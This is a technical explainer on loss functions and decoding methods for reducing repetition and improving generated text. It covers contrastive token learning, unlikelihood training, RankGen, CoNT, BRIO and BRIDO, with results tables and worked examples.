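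After the step, "cool" has a probability of 0.34 with cross-entropy alone, 0.51 with the unlikelihood penalty added and 0.69 with the contrastive loss added. (Real training changes the network's weights and not the logits directly, so "peel" would move a little too.)

However, doubling the cross-entropy loss would bring "cool" to 0.68, so the contrastive loss adds very little when the repeated token already dominates. It matters more when probability is spread over a large vocabulary. Say "cool" has 2%, "boil" 8%, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 90%. Cross-entropy and the unlikelihood penalty each push "boil" down with a weight of 0.08. The contrastive loss leaves out the other tokens, so its weight on "boil" is 0.08/(0.02 + 0.08) = 0.8, ten times as large. The push is just as strong when "boil" would also have been a sensible continuation.

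### Results on Wikipedia text

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 (2019) on Wikitext-103 separately with each loss. The contrastive loss used a window of 60 preceding tokens and applied only to the first 150 tokens of each 512-token training passage. They then prompted each model with 50 tokens of an unseen article and generated the next 100 by greedy decoding.

| Training loss | Repeated tokens (%) | Repeated four-token sequences (%) | Perplexity, 512-token passages | Perplexity, 50-token passages |
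|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.0 | 50.9 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 60.9 | 33.9 | 18.9 | 26.6 |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 52.0 | 14.4 | 18.9 | 27.4 |
| Noise-contrastive estimation | 57.2 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| Contrastive token loss | 22.1 | 0.8 | 18.7 | 64.0 |
| Human text | 29.9 | 1.1 | – | – |

The contrastive loss nearly eliminated repeated four-token sequences. It also reduced single-token repetition below the human rate, which looks like overcorrection, since ordinary writing has to reuse names and words like "of".

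Perplexity barely changed on long passages but more than doubled on short ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute the increase to the mismatch between the lengths of the training and test passages, and they argue from sample texts that quality did not suffer. But the mismatch was the same for the other losses, and their perplexities rose far less. All of the 50-token test lies within the stretch of text that the contrastive loss covered, while most of the 512-token test lies outside it. The long-passage figure may therefore understate how much the contrastive loss raises perplexity.

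Noise-contrastive estimation is the most informative baseline for judging what comparison adds. It raises the correct token's logit and lowers those of the negatives, but never compares the correct token with the negatives. Jiang and colleagues credit this comparison for the large gap between noise-contrastive estimation and their contrastive loss. However, the two losses also differ in weighting. Their version of noise-contrastive estimation averages over the negatives, so with 60 of them each gets a weight of at most 1/60, while the contrastive loss can put nearly all its weight on one. They also did not test a pairwise loss, which would compare each negative with the correct token separately, so the experiment does not show whether putting all the negatives in one softmax is better.

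The unlikelihood baseline may also have been weak. When Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned a larger GPT-2 with the sequence-level penalty, repeated four-word sequences fell from 50.6% to 4.2%, a much bigger improvement than in the table. They used 10,000 updates, whereas Jiang and colleagues applied the sequence-level penalty for only the last 1,500 steps. Jiang and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a tenth of the usual value, because at the full rate the model produced strings like "blind blind blind".

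Random sampling also reduces repetition and needs no retraining. When the ordinary model drew each token from its 50 most probable candidates, only 1.7% of four-token sequences were repeats. Crowd workers still preferred the contrastively trained model's greedy text to these samples, by 58% to 36%. They also preferred it to text from a model trained with unlikelihood at both levels, by 48% to 43%, but this difference was not statistically significant. They preferred human text to the contrastive model's by 67% to 27%. Before this evaluation, Jiang and colleagues discarded every pair in which either text had more than 5% repeated four-token sequences. That removed the cases where contrastive training should help most, so the small difference between contrastive and unlikelihood training suggests that the two methods produce about equally good text when neither output is repetitive.

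### Results on dialogue

The second experiment used BlenderBot, a chat model with 400 million parameters, and a mixture of five conversation datasets. Contrastive training cut repeated four-token sequences from 6.6% to 0.05%, compared with 0.06% in human replies and 0.28% with unlikelihood training at both levels. Single-token repetition fell from 25.8% to 9.2%, slightly above the human 8.3%, so this time the training did not overcorrect. Perplexity rose from 13.3 to 14.7.

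Replies are usually about 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for a loop. Some repetition still occurred, and one reply from the contrastively trained model ended "You dance? I do. You dance? I do."

### The number of negative tokens

Jiang and colleagues tried windows of 10 to 150 preceding tokens on the Wikipedia text. Short windows did little to reduce repetition. A window of 60 tokens gave the fewest repeated four-token sequences, and longer windows were worse. On both tasks, a window of about an eighth of the maximum text length often worked well.

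More negatives helped only up to a point, but the test does not isolate the effect of their number, because a longer window also reaches further back. With a ten-token window, a phrase from two sentences earlier is not a negative, so the loss cannot discourage the model from copying it. A word last used 150 tokens ago is less likely to be part of a loop, so lowering its probability may mostly add noise.

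### Repetition after 2022

Newer models repeat themselves less in ordinary use, but the problem has returned in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested several on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped when they nearly always chose the most probable token, while several instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, looped little. With greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, one 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model that generated its training text looped in only 4%.

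They attribute much of this to imperfect learning. Suppose that at some step the training text continues with the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If a small model cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones, maximum likelihood trains it to give each of the five a probability of 14%. The restatement keeps its 30%, so greedy decoding repeatedly chooses it. A contrastive token loss could lower the probability of the restatement, but the model still could not tell which of the five steps is right.

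Loops can also repeat the same ideas in different words. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that deduplication methods that work on simple repeated phrases miss such loops. A window of 60 recent tokens would probably miss many of them too, because the wording changes and one round of the argument can be longer than the window. Models still produce degenerate text without a reasoning task. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of texts that models wrote without a set topic contained degenerate passages, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models.

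*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the model's internal representations of tokens instead of their logits. When Jiang and colleagues tested this training with greedy decoding, it left repetition almost unchanged, with 49.5% of four-token sequences repeated. Repetition was 0.9% when the training was combined with the decoding method that Su and colleagues designed for it.

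*Antislop* (2025) reverses the usual arrangement by using one negative and several preferred tokens. It targets patterns that a model overuses across many texts, such as the name "Elara" in fiction. In the training example, the text stops just before the name, the name's first token is the negative, and the preferred alternatives include "Nadia" and "Freya". This suits cases with many acceptable continuations and only one cliché.

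### Correct repeats and wrong answers

A repeated token is often the right one. Welleck and colleagues found that 49% of the next words in Wikitext-103 had already appeared in the previous 128 words. On their test set, 62.7% of the ordinary model's top predictions were repeats and 35.2% were wrong repeats, so about 44% of the repeats were correct. Contrastive token learning never uses the correct token as a negative, so it does not directly penalize a correct repeat. But a word like "it" becomes a negative at every nearby position where another word comes next, and the model may become less likely to repeat it in general. The below-human repetition rate on Wikipedia text is consistent with this.

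The loss also doesn't measure the quality of a whole answer. It would discourage "Boil it, boil it", but neither the three-minute egg response nor the advice to microwave an egg in its shell contains any suspicious repetition. In one of the samples from Jiang and colleagues, the prompt is a passage about a man who married around the year 752. The contrastively trained model continued it by writing that Henry VIII granted permission for some construction in 758, centuries before he was born. Only 21% of the tokens in that continuation were repeats, compared with 61% for the model with unlikelihood training, so it counted as the better text by that measure.

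## Ranking texts by learned similarity in RankGen and CoNT

RankGen and CoNT, both from 2022, score a whole candidate response by the similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. RankGen is a separate model that chooses among texts while a generator writes them, without changing the generator. CoNT trains the generator itself and uses the generator's hidden states as the embeddings. RankGen uses Sohn's joint form without calling it "N-pair", while CoNT uses that name for a different loss.

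### How RankGen learns to score

*RankGen* (Krishna, Chang and colleagues, 2022) first tested whether language models give the true continuation of a passage a higher probability than other text. It took 256-token openings from Wikipedia articles and compared the probability of the next 128 tokens with that of a random stretch from elsewhere in the same article. GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) gave the true continuation the higher probability in 63.3% of cases, while people picked it 91.0% of the time. When the alternative was a continuation GPT-2 XL had generated, the model gave the human text the higher probability in only 4.6% of cases.

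The 4.6% is partly due to the model's continuations being generated with nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This excludes the very improbable words that people sometimes use, so the generated text is bound to have a high probability.

RankGen's lead over GPT-2 also depends on the score used for GPT-2. Text made of common phrases has a high probability after almost any opening, so Krishna and colleagues tried dividing the probability of a continuation by its probability without the opening. With this score, a smaller GPT-2 picked the true continuation of a book passage from 11 candidates 62.3% of the time, compared with 25.5% using the uncorrected probability. A RankGen model trained on books reached 94.4%. Like InfoNCE, RankGen's loss trains its score toward a similar ratio.

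RankGen is an encoder with 1.2 billion parameters. Each training example has three parts: an opening of 256 words, the 10 to 128 words that really follow it, and a continuation of the same opening by T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model. The encoder turns each part into a vector. If x is the vector of the opening and y that of the true continuation, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(x·y) / (sum over j of exp(x·y_j) + sum over j of exp(x·g_j)) ]

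The sums run over all the true continuations y_j and all the machine-written ones g_j in the batch. The loss is the joint form, written as a softmax. A batch has 1,536 examples, so each opening has 1,535 human-written negatives and 1,536 written by T5-XXL, 3,071 in total. The examples share negatives, as in Sohn's batches, so the encoder computes only 4,608 vectors.

Sohn drew each pair in a batch from a different class, whereas Krishna and colleagues drew the whole batch from one document. A negative from the same novel often shares the true continuation's characters, setting and style, so the encoder cannot tell the two apart by topic alone. Van den Oord and colleagues saw a similar benefit in speech when the negatives came from the same speaker.

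The machine-written negatives, by contrast, usually stay on the subject but may repeat themselves or invent facts. Only one of the 1,536 in a batch continues the given opening, while the others continue different openings from the same document. If that one text has a high score, the joint form can still give it a large share of the push away from the opening. This happens even when T5-XXL has written a good continuation, because the loss counts every machine-written text as a negative.

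### How the scores steer beam search

Ordinary beam search extends several partial texts one token at a time and keeps the most probable ones. In the RankGen version, the encoder's score decides which partial texts survive. The settings that worked best were as follows:

1. The generator holds two partial texts and writes ten possible extensions of each, every one 20 tokens long, by nucleus sampling.
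2. RankGen computes the dot product between the opening and each of the 20 extended texts.
3. The two texts with the highest scores survive, and the generator extends them in the next round.

A continuation of 128 tokens takes seven rounds, and the generator writes about 20 times as much text as the final continuation contains. In a simpler procedure, the generator writes 20 complete continuations and RankGen picks the one it scores highest. Both procedures work with any generator, since RankGen uses only the text, not the generator's probabilities.

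RankGen can only choose among the texts the generator produces. If all 20 responses to the egg question recommended three minutes, RankGen couldn't choose the ten-minute response. If the 20 included both, RankGen might well choose the wrong one, because its training doesn't directly teach it how long an egg takes to cook. Krishna and colleagues report that some of the chosen texts contained factual errors. They also warn that someone with access to the encoder could probably construct gibberish that gets a high score.

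### RankGen against ordinary sampling

The main automatic measure was MAUVE, which compares a large collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human ones. It runs up to 100 and is higher when the two are more alike. The table gives averages over four generators, each of which continued both books and Wikipedia articles:

| Method | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.4 |
| Nucleus sampling | 77.3 |
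| Best of 20 samples by language-model probability | 65.2 |
| Best of 20 samples by word overlap with the opening | 79.7 |
| Best of 20 samples by RankGen | 83.4 |
| RankGen beam search | 85.0 |

Choosing the most probable of the 20 drafts gave a much worse result than taking one at random, so the gain does not come simply from writing 20 drafts. Even just counting the words shared with the opening captured about a third of RankGen's improvement. The benefit also varied. On books, a version of T5-XXL already fine-tuned on books scored 92.6 with nucleus sampling and 92.2 with RankGen beam search. That difference means little, because scores for one setting that Krishna and colleagues ran five times had a standard deviation of 1.5.

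The judges hired for the human comparison were mostly English teachers and writers, who did not know which method had produced which text. Three people judged each of 200 pairs, and the majority preferred RankGen beam search to nucleus sampling in 74.5% of them. This figure was 81% with a small GPT-2 as the generator and 68% with T5-XXL. All three judges agreed on about half of the pairs. Of the reasons they gave for choosing RankGen's text, 81% concerned its fit with the opening, most often relevance or continuity, and only 4.7% mentioned less repetition. The judges compared RankGen's choice from many drafts with a single sample, so their preference does not show how well a simpler way of choosing would have done.

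The extra drafts make generation slower. One nucleus sample took 0.8 seconds, generating and ranking 20 complete samples took 2.5 seconds, and the best beam search took 5.9 seconds. Nearly all the added time is spent generating text, since scoring a text takes only 1% to 10% as long as generating it. Each of the largest encoders took two days to train on 128 Google TPU chips.

### What RankGen's negatives contribute

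Krishna and colleagues trained versions of RankGen on books, each with only one source of negatives. The first two columns of numbers show how often each version picked the true continuation of a book passage over one alternative. The MAUVE scores are for the samples each version chose as the best of 20, and are averaged over books and Wikipedia.

| Negatives in training | Against another passage of the book (%) | Against machine-written text (%) | MAUVE |
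|---|---|---|---|
| Same document | 99.1 | 69.8 | 81.4 |
| Machine-written | 80.2 | 94.7 | 80.2 |
| Both | 99.1 | 92.0 | 82.6 |

Training on each source of negatives mainly helped the encoder reject negatives of that kind. Machine-written negatives reduced repetition more. With them, 17.8% of the tokens in the chosen texts had appeared within the previous 20 tokens, compared with 20.0% with same-document negatives and 15.4% in human text. Using both sources gave the highest MAUVE score, but it was only about one point higher than with same-document negatives alone.

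RankGen also varied the batch size for a version of the model trained on books, Wikipedia, news and web text. In one test, the model had to find the true continuation among all the candidate passages in a book, 2,538 on average. In the other, it chose the best of 20 sampled continuations for each Wikipedia opening.

| Examples per batch | Negatives per opening | True continuation ranked first (%) | MAUVE |
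|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 511 | 24.3 | 85.8 |
| 512 | 1,023 | 31.7 | 86.1 |
| 768 | 1,535 | 34.6 | 85.9 |
| 1,536 | 3,071 | 41.5 | 87.3 |

Training with six times as many negatives made the encoder much better at finding the right passage in a book but improved the generated text only slightly. Choosing the best of 20 drafts is easier than finding one passage among thousands and may not require such fine distinctions. Part of either gain could also come from more data, because all the models trained for 100,000 updates, so those with larger batches processed more text.

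### Where CoNT gets its candidates

RankGen's generator doesn't learn from the comparisons. An, Feng and colleagues (2022) designed *CoNT* so that the generator would learn from such comparisons. They worked mainly on tasks with a human-written reference for each input, such as translation and summarization, and used models in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. *CoNT* averages the encoder's hidden states to get an embedding of the input and the decoder's hidden states to get an embedding of the output. The score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.

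A simple way to train such a score is InfoNCE with in-batch negatives. For a German sentence, the preferred response is its English reference, and the negatives are the references for other sentences in the batch. This method barely improved translation. An and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that ordinary training had already moved unrelated sentences away from the reference, so contrasting them again mostly widened an existing gap. The plots still showed no separation between good and bad translations of the same sentence.

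CoNT therefore adds the model's own outputs as negatives. The model first trains with maximum likelihood alone until the loss on held-out data stops falling, because an untrained model would generate only nonsense. After that, it generates several candidates for every training input. Most tasks use 16 negatives, 12 from the model and 4 from the batch. As the model improves, its candidates do too, so the negatives become harder without a separate search.

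The 12 candidates come from diverse beam search. Ordinary beam search often returns texts that differ by only a word or a comma. Diverse beam search divides the search into groups and penalizes each group for choosing the same tokens as earlier groups. CoNT gives each candidate its own group, which makes the candidates as different as possible.

### A hinge loss with graded margins

CoNT next ranks the candidates by their resemblance to the reference. For translation it uses BLEU, which measures how many runs of one to four words a text shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. For every pair of candidates, the one with the higher BLEU should also have the higher similarity to the input. If s_b is the better candidate's similarity and s_w the worse one's, the loss is

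L = sum over pairs of max(0, s_w − s_b + 0.01 × rank gap)

This is a hinge loss, which is zero for any pair that already satisfies its margin. The margin grows with the number of places between the two candidates in the ranking. (BRIO, by Liu and colleagues, applies the same kind of loss to the generator's log-probability.) CoNT adds its hinge loss to the usual cross-entropy loss, so the model still learns from the reference token by token.

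Take a German sentence whose reference translation is "Boil the egg for ten minutes." The model has also written "Cook the egg for ten minutes" and "Boil the egg for three minutes." Ignoring punctuation, their BLEU scores are 76 and 54. Suppose the similarities to the German sentence are 0.80 for the reference, 0.77 for "Cook" and 0.79 for "three minutes". The three pairs then give:

- Reference and "Cook": the margin is 0.01, and 0.77 − 0.80 + 0.01 = −0.02, so the loss is 0.
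- Reference and "three minutes": the margin is 0.02, and 0.79 − 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.01. The order is right, but the gap is too small.
- "Cook" and "three minutes": the margin is 0.01, and 0.79 − 0.77 + 0.01 = 0.03, because the order is wrong.

The total loss is 0.04. Each pair with a nonzero loss pushes its better member up and its worse member down by the same amount. The table compares these pushes with those of InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1, with the reference as the preferred response and the other two as negatives. The two losses have different scales, so only the signs and the proportions within a column matter.

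| Candidate | BLEU | Similarity | Push from CoNT | Push from InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil … ten minutes (reference) | 100 | 0.80 | +1 | +0.62 |
| Cook … ten minutes | 76 | 0.77 | +1 | −0.28 |
| Boil … three minutes | 54 | 0.79 | −2 | −0.34 |

InfoNCE lowers the similarity of a correct translation used as a negative almost as strongly as that of a wrong one. CoNT raises the correct translation's similarity, because it ranks above "three minutes" but currently has a lower similarity.

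All the margins can be met at once. If the similarities, in ranked order, were 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, all three pairs would meet their margins exactly and the loss would be zero. In longer lists, spacing the similarities 0.01 apart also satisfies every pair.

However, the ranking ignores how much the BLEU scores differ. Two neighbors in the list get a margin of 0.01 whether their scores differ by one point or by 40. The four references from other sentences are also ranked, and their order must depend largely on accidental overlap in words like "the". BLEU is also only a rough guide to meaning. "Peel the egg for ten minutes" would score 76, the same as "Cook the egg for ten minutes", because each differs from the reference only in its first word.

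### Two meanings of "N-pair"

An and colleagues call CoNT's loss an "N-pairs contrastive loss", but it is a pairwise loss with graded margins rather than Sohn's formula. Sohn's "N pairs" are the pairs of images that make up a batch, whereas CoNT's pairs are comparisons between candidates for the same input. Sixteen candidates form 120 such pairs.

Sohn himself used "N-pair loss" broadly, for any loss that used his batch construction, and added "mc" (for multi-class) to the name of the joint form and "ovo" to that of the one-vs-one form. The one-vs-one form is closer to CoNT's loss because both add up separate comparisons. Unlike CoNT's loss, though, it has no margins and never compares two negatives, since every comparison includes the preferred response. An and colleagues mention Sohn only for extending the triplet loss to many classes and pairs, and they take their margins from a different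 method, which chooses sentences for a summary.

A claim that the N-pair loss improves text generation could therefore refer to either formula. CoNT provides evidence for graded pairs. It also tested the joint form, which it calls InfoNCE, and found it weaker.

### Similarity in decoding

Ordinary beam search would ignore the similarity that CoNT has learned. An and colleagues therefore use it to choose the final output. Beam search first produces a small set of complete candidates, 12 for Romanian-English translation. The method then picks the candidate with the highest value of

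α × similarity + (1 − α) × likelihood

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the likelihood decides alone, and with α = 1 the similarity does. They used 0.5 for Romanian-English translation and values from 0.2 to 0.5 elsewhere.

Suppose the model gives "Boil the egg for three minutes" a likelihood of 0.22 and a similarity of 0.74, and gives the ten-minute version 0.20 and 0.80. Beam search alone would return the three-minute version. With α = 0.5, the totals are 0.48 and 0.50, so the method returns the ten-minute version. A large enough difference in likelihood would reverse this choice.

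CoNT's ranking resembles RankGen's simpler method of writing complete texts and choosing the best, but it adds almost no time to the beam search. The model has already computed the hidden states while writing the candidates, so it only needs to average them and compare the directions of the averages. CoNT needs extra computation during training instead.

### CoNT's results on translation

The first column of figures is for the WMT'16 Romanian-English test with T5-small, a pre-trained model with 60 million parameters. The other three models were not pre-trained. All figures are BLEU scores.

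| Training | Romanian-English, T5-small | Romanian-English | German-English | English-German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 28.21 | 25.78 | 34.18 | 27.30 |
| InfoNCE, batch negatives | 27.79 | 25.49 | 34.45 | 27.28 |
| CoNT with InfoNCE | 29.64 | 25.74 | 34.46 | 27.35 |
| N-pairs, batch negatives | 29.86 | 26.15 | 34.47 | 27.41 |
| CoNT with N-pairs | 30.91 | 27.70 | 35.55 | 28.04 |
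| CoNT with N-pairs, ordinary beam search | 30.54 | 27.42 | 34.69 | 27.77 |

The full CoNT method beat maximum likelihood in every column, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. The previous best contrastive method, CLAPS, reached 29.41 with T5-small. CLAPS makes its negatives by perturbing the reference's embedding, so they are not texts the model would write. CoNT with InfoNCE was barely better than CLAPS, and most of CoNT's lead came with the change from InfoNCE to another loss.

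For T5-small, training accounts for 2.33 of the 2.70 points gained, and using similarity in decoding adds the other 0.37. On German-English, decoding adds more than training, 0.86 points compared with 0.51. Much of what the model had learned about good translations here was in its embeddings and affected its output only when the decoding rule used them.

The choice of loss affected whether the similarity helped in decoding. On German-English, values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 raised BLEU after training with N-pairs but not after training with InfoNCE. This may be because InfoNCE mainly trains the model to separate the reference from everything else, while in decoding the model has to choose between imperfect candidates with no reference among them.

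BLEU may overstate CoNT's gains, because CoNT also uses BLEU to rank candidates in training. An and colleagues checked for this with BERTScore, which compares meanings using a neural network. On Romanian-English with T5-small, BERTScore rose from 69.09 to 69.33, much less than the 2.70-point gain in BLEU. On German-English it rose from 62.28 to 63.38. The translations improved by this measure too, but some of the BLEU gain on Romanian-English probably comes from matching the reference's wording more closely.

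### Summaries and human rankings

On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, T5-small scored 36.10 on ROUGE-1 after maximum-likelihood training, 37.89 with CLAPS and 39.66 with CoNT. With batch negatives alone, it scored 36.34 with InfoNCE and 37.76 with the N-pairs loss, so adding the model's own outputs as negatives raised the N-pairs score by about two points. CoNT also raised BERTScore from 44.10 to 46.78, a larger improvement than on either translation test. PEGASUS, a stronger summarizer with about 560 million parameters, improved much less, from 47.21 to 47.76 on ROUGE-1.

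Two annotators also ranked texts from four sources, for 60 German-English translations and 60 XSum summaries. A rank of 1 is best.

| Average rank | Translation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 1.20 | 1.86 |
| CoNT | 2.48 | 2.20 |
| Contrastive training with batch negatives | 3.04 | 2.82 |
| Maximum likelihood | 3.29 | 3.13 |

CoNT came second on both tasks, and on summaries it was much closer to the human reference. But the test was small, and raters were told to judge fluency, coherence and personal preference, not whether a translation was accurate. The published examples include mistakes that such a test could miss. In one German sentence, a speaker asks for salt or pepper. The maximum-likelihood model correctly translated this as "give me salt or pepper", while CoNT produced "i'll give me salt or pepper". CoNT came closer on another sentence, about losing shelf space,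 which it translated as "losing the shelf" and the maximum-likelihood model as "lose real galleries".

### The cost of training on the model's own outputs

Training with CoNT takes two to four times as long as maximum likelihood training. It needs the initial stage of ordinary training, then generates new candidates at every step. Generation is slow because each token depends on the one before, whereas maximum likelihood training can process all the tokens of a reference at once. Comparing each candidate with the reference also takes time, which An and colleagues reduced by moving the word matching to the GPU.

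An and colleagues found two ways to save training time on German-English translation. Cutting the model's own outputs from 75% to 50% of the negatives still left CoNT 1.0 BLEU points ahead of maximum likelihood. Stopping contrastive training after 10,000 steps instead of about 40,000 kept a lead of 0.8 points. Replacing all the batch negatives with the model's own outputs made training slower but no better. They say that increasing the total number of candidates continued to improve results, and that they chose 16 for efficiency.

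### Why pairs can beat the joint form

CoNT's results seem to contradict Sohn's, since he found that the joint form usually beat one-vs-one comparisons on the same images. But the two experiments use different kinds of negatives. In Sohn's car photos, every negative shows the wrong model, and if the right model is a Beetle, a Mini and a Fiat 500 are equally wrong. The class labels don't rank the negatives, so comparing them with each other gains nothing. The loss only has to divide its push among them, and a softmax gives the hardest negative a larger share.

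CoNT's negatives vary in quality. "Cook the egg for ten minutes" is a negative only because it isn't the reference, and the joint form lowers its score however good it is. Graded pairs use the fact that it is better than "three minutes". They also make much more use of the negatives. Even if the reference is one of 16 candidates, only 15 of the 120 pairs include it, and the other 105 compare two negatives. Decoding involves the same kind of comparison, between two texts that both fall short of the reference.

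In Sohn's one-vs-one form, many easy negatives can outweigh a hard one. The hinge avoids this by giving zero weight to pairs that meet their margin, but it gives all the remaining pairs equal weight, however badly the model ranks them.

If N-pairs outperforms InfoNCE because it learns from graded quality, switching to it should help most when the candidates include the model's own outputs. This was true in the three translation tests without pre-training, where the switch gained at most 0.66 points with batch negatives alone and between 0.69 and 1.96 points with the model's own outputs included. With T5-small, however, the switch gained 2.07 points with batch negatives alone and only 1.27 with the model's own outputs included. Batch negatives are unrelated sentences, which offer little graded quality to learn from, so something else about the loss must have helped there. Perhaps the hinge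 stops pushing unrelated sentences away once they are far enough, whereas InfoNCE continues and disturbs what the model learned in pre-training.

When An and colleagues replaced InfoNCE, they introduced a hinge, margins and comparisons among negatives all at once. They did not test a hinge loss that compares only the reference with each candidate, which would have shown how much the comparisons among negatives contribute.

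## Ranking texts by the generator's own probability in BRIO and PRO

CoNT's ranking loss acts on embeddings, so a model can learn that one translation is better than another without becoming much more likely to write the better one. BRIO (2022) and PRO (2023) apply a ranking loss to the log-probability that the generator gives each candidate. A generator writes by choosing probable tokens, so changing this ranking also changes what it writes.

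The ten-minute and three-minute egg responses have the same length and differ in one word. If a loss raises the log-probability of the first and lowers that of the second by the same amount, the two changes cancel on the shared opening, "Boil it for". At the next position, the loss raises the logit of "ten", lowers that of "three" and leaves every other logit unchanged. It then makes "minutes" more likely after "ten" and less likely after "three". Lowering its probability after "three" is useless, since a model that has written "three" should still write "minutes" next. BRIO and PRO both keep some maximum-likelihood training, which helps to limit such damage.

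### How BRIO trains a summarizer

BRIO starts from a summarizer, either BART or PEGASUS, that has already been trained with maximum likelihood. Liu and colleagues used diverse beam search to generate 16 summaries of each training article, then ordered them by ROUGE against the human-written reference. BRIO generates these candidates only once, before the ranking stage, while CoNT generates new ones at every step.

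The score of a summary S with l tokens is

f(S) = log p(S) / l^α

and the loss is

L = cross-entropy of the reference + γ × sum over pairs of max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + λ × rank gap)

The sum runs over all 120 pairs of candidates. The second term is CoNT's hinge loss with a different score.

The exponent α decides how the score treats length. Say two summaries have 40 and 60 tokens, and both average −0.5 per token, so that their log-probabilities are −20 and −30:

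| Exponent α | Score, 40 tokens | Score, 60 tokens | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | −20 | −30 | Shorter |
| 0.6 (used for XSum) | −2.19 | −2.57 | Shorter |
| 1 (average per token) | −0.5 | −0.5 | Equal |
| 2 (used for CNN/DailyMail) | −0.0125 | −0.0083 | Longer |

Liu and colleagues took each exponent from the base model's beam search, which uses it to compare texts of different lengths. Training therefore ranks summaries by the same quantity that the search uses to pick its output. The exponent also affects how large the margin λ and the ranking loss weight γ need to be. With α = 2, the score of a 50-token summary is its log-probability divided by 2,500, which is why a margin of only 0.001 worked on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.1 on XSum. Dividing by such a large number also makes γ = 100 less extreme than it looks.

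### BRIO's results

Liu and colleagues tested two versions. One used the full loss and wrote its own summaries. The other used only the ranking loss and chose among summaries that the base model had written. The figures are ROUGE-1 scores on three collections of news articles:

| | Base model | Choosing among the base model's summaries | Writing new summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 44.29 | 47.28 | 47.78 |
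| XSum | 47.46 | 48.13 | 49.07 |
| New York Times | 55.78 | 55.98 | 57.75 |

BRIO set records on CNN/DailyMail and XSum in 2022. On the *New York Times* articles, choosing better among the old summaries gained only 0.2 points, while changing what the model writes gained 2.0. An earlier method, SimCLS, trained a separate model to choose among BART's summaries and reached 46.67 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.6 points below the version of BRIO that chooses among them with the generator's own probabilities.

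The trained model also ranked summaries better, giving the best of a set a higher probability than the worst in 79.63% of cases, up from 54.80% for BART. It still had difficulty ordering a full set. Across 16 of the model's own candidates, the rank correlation between probability and ROUGE rose from 0.05 to 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match.

The maximum-likelihood term was essential. ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail rose steadily from 44.29 to 47.78 as γ increased from 0 to 100, but fell to 46.83 when γ was 1,000. With the ranking loss alone, the model could no longer work as a generator. That loss constrains only the relative scores of 16 complete texts, and a model can get those right while assigning poor probabilities to individual tokens.

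### The number of candidates

Liu and colleagues varied the width of the beam search, which is the number of partial texts it keeps during generation, but not the number of candidates in training, so their results do not show whether training with 16 candidates is better than training with four. Widening the beam from 4 to 100 lowered BART's ROUGE-1 from 44.29 to 42.79, because the search found more poor summaries to which BART gave high probability. The same change raised BRIO's score from 47.78 to 48.23. A model that ranks candidates well can therefore benefit from a wider search.

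Lee, Goka and Ko (2025) trained *BRIDO*, a later variant of BRIO, with 16 and 32 candidates, and their best model on each of two datasets used 32. They tuned several other settings in the same search, so this is only weak evidence that training with more candidates helps.

When Liu and colleagues had the trained model generate new candidates and trained it again on them, ROUGE-1 rose slightly, from 47.78 to 48.01. The choice of candidates also matters. Adams and Nguyen (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, built large pools of candidate summaries of scientific texts and trained on different subsets. For relevance, the best subsets had large gaps in metric score, and the model already ranked their candidates in largely the same order as the metric. This goes against the usual advice to look for hard negatives. One possible reason is that small differences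 in metric score are often noise, and where the two rankings differ, the metric's may be wrong.

### Learning the metric's faults

A model that learns to rank texts as ROUGE does will also learn ROUGE's errors. Liu and colleagues checked for this by ordering the candidates by BERTScore instead. ROUGE-1 still rose to 47.53, and BERTScore improved slightly more than with the ROUGE order, so the gains did not depend on the quirks of one metric. However, both metrics compare a summary with the same reference, so neither can detect a fault in the reference.

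Lee and colleagues found that the CNN/DailyMail references, which are the highlights printed with each article, often contain information that the article lacks. They measured this with QAFactEval, which generates questions from a summary and checks whether the answers match those in the article. They also asked GPT-4 to rate each summary's consistency with the article from 1 to 5.

| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1 | QAFactEval (%) | GPT-4 consistency |
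|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.24 | 80.6 | 4.42 |
| BRIO | 47.74 | 65.9 | 4.45 |
| BRIDO | 45.81 | 75.5 | 4.55 |
| References | – | 48.6 | 4.43 |

BRIO moved the model's QAFactEval score almost halfway towards the references' low score, but none of GPT-4's ratings got worse. QAFactEval gives higher scores to summaries that copy the article's wording, and BART copies more than BRIO does. Only 9% of the two-word sequences in BART's summaries are absent from the article, compared with 24% for BRIO, so some of the 15-point drop is probably a penalty for paraphrasing. Neither measure establishes how much accuracy BRIO lost, and Lee and colleagues left human evaluation to future work.

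BRIDO keeps BRIO's loss but orders the candidates by each one's average ROUGE overlap with the others. The idea is that candidates will share the facts that the article supports and differ in their made-up details. This fails if most candidates share an error. If most of a model's egg responses give three minutes, BRIDO would rank the ten-minute response near the bottom, even if ten minutes is correct.

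Ranking can also remove faults. Some CNN/DailyMail references contain the phrase "click here", left over from a web link. The phrase appeared in 96 of BART's test summaries and none of BRIO's, probably because candidates containing it rarely had a high ROUGE score.

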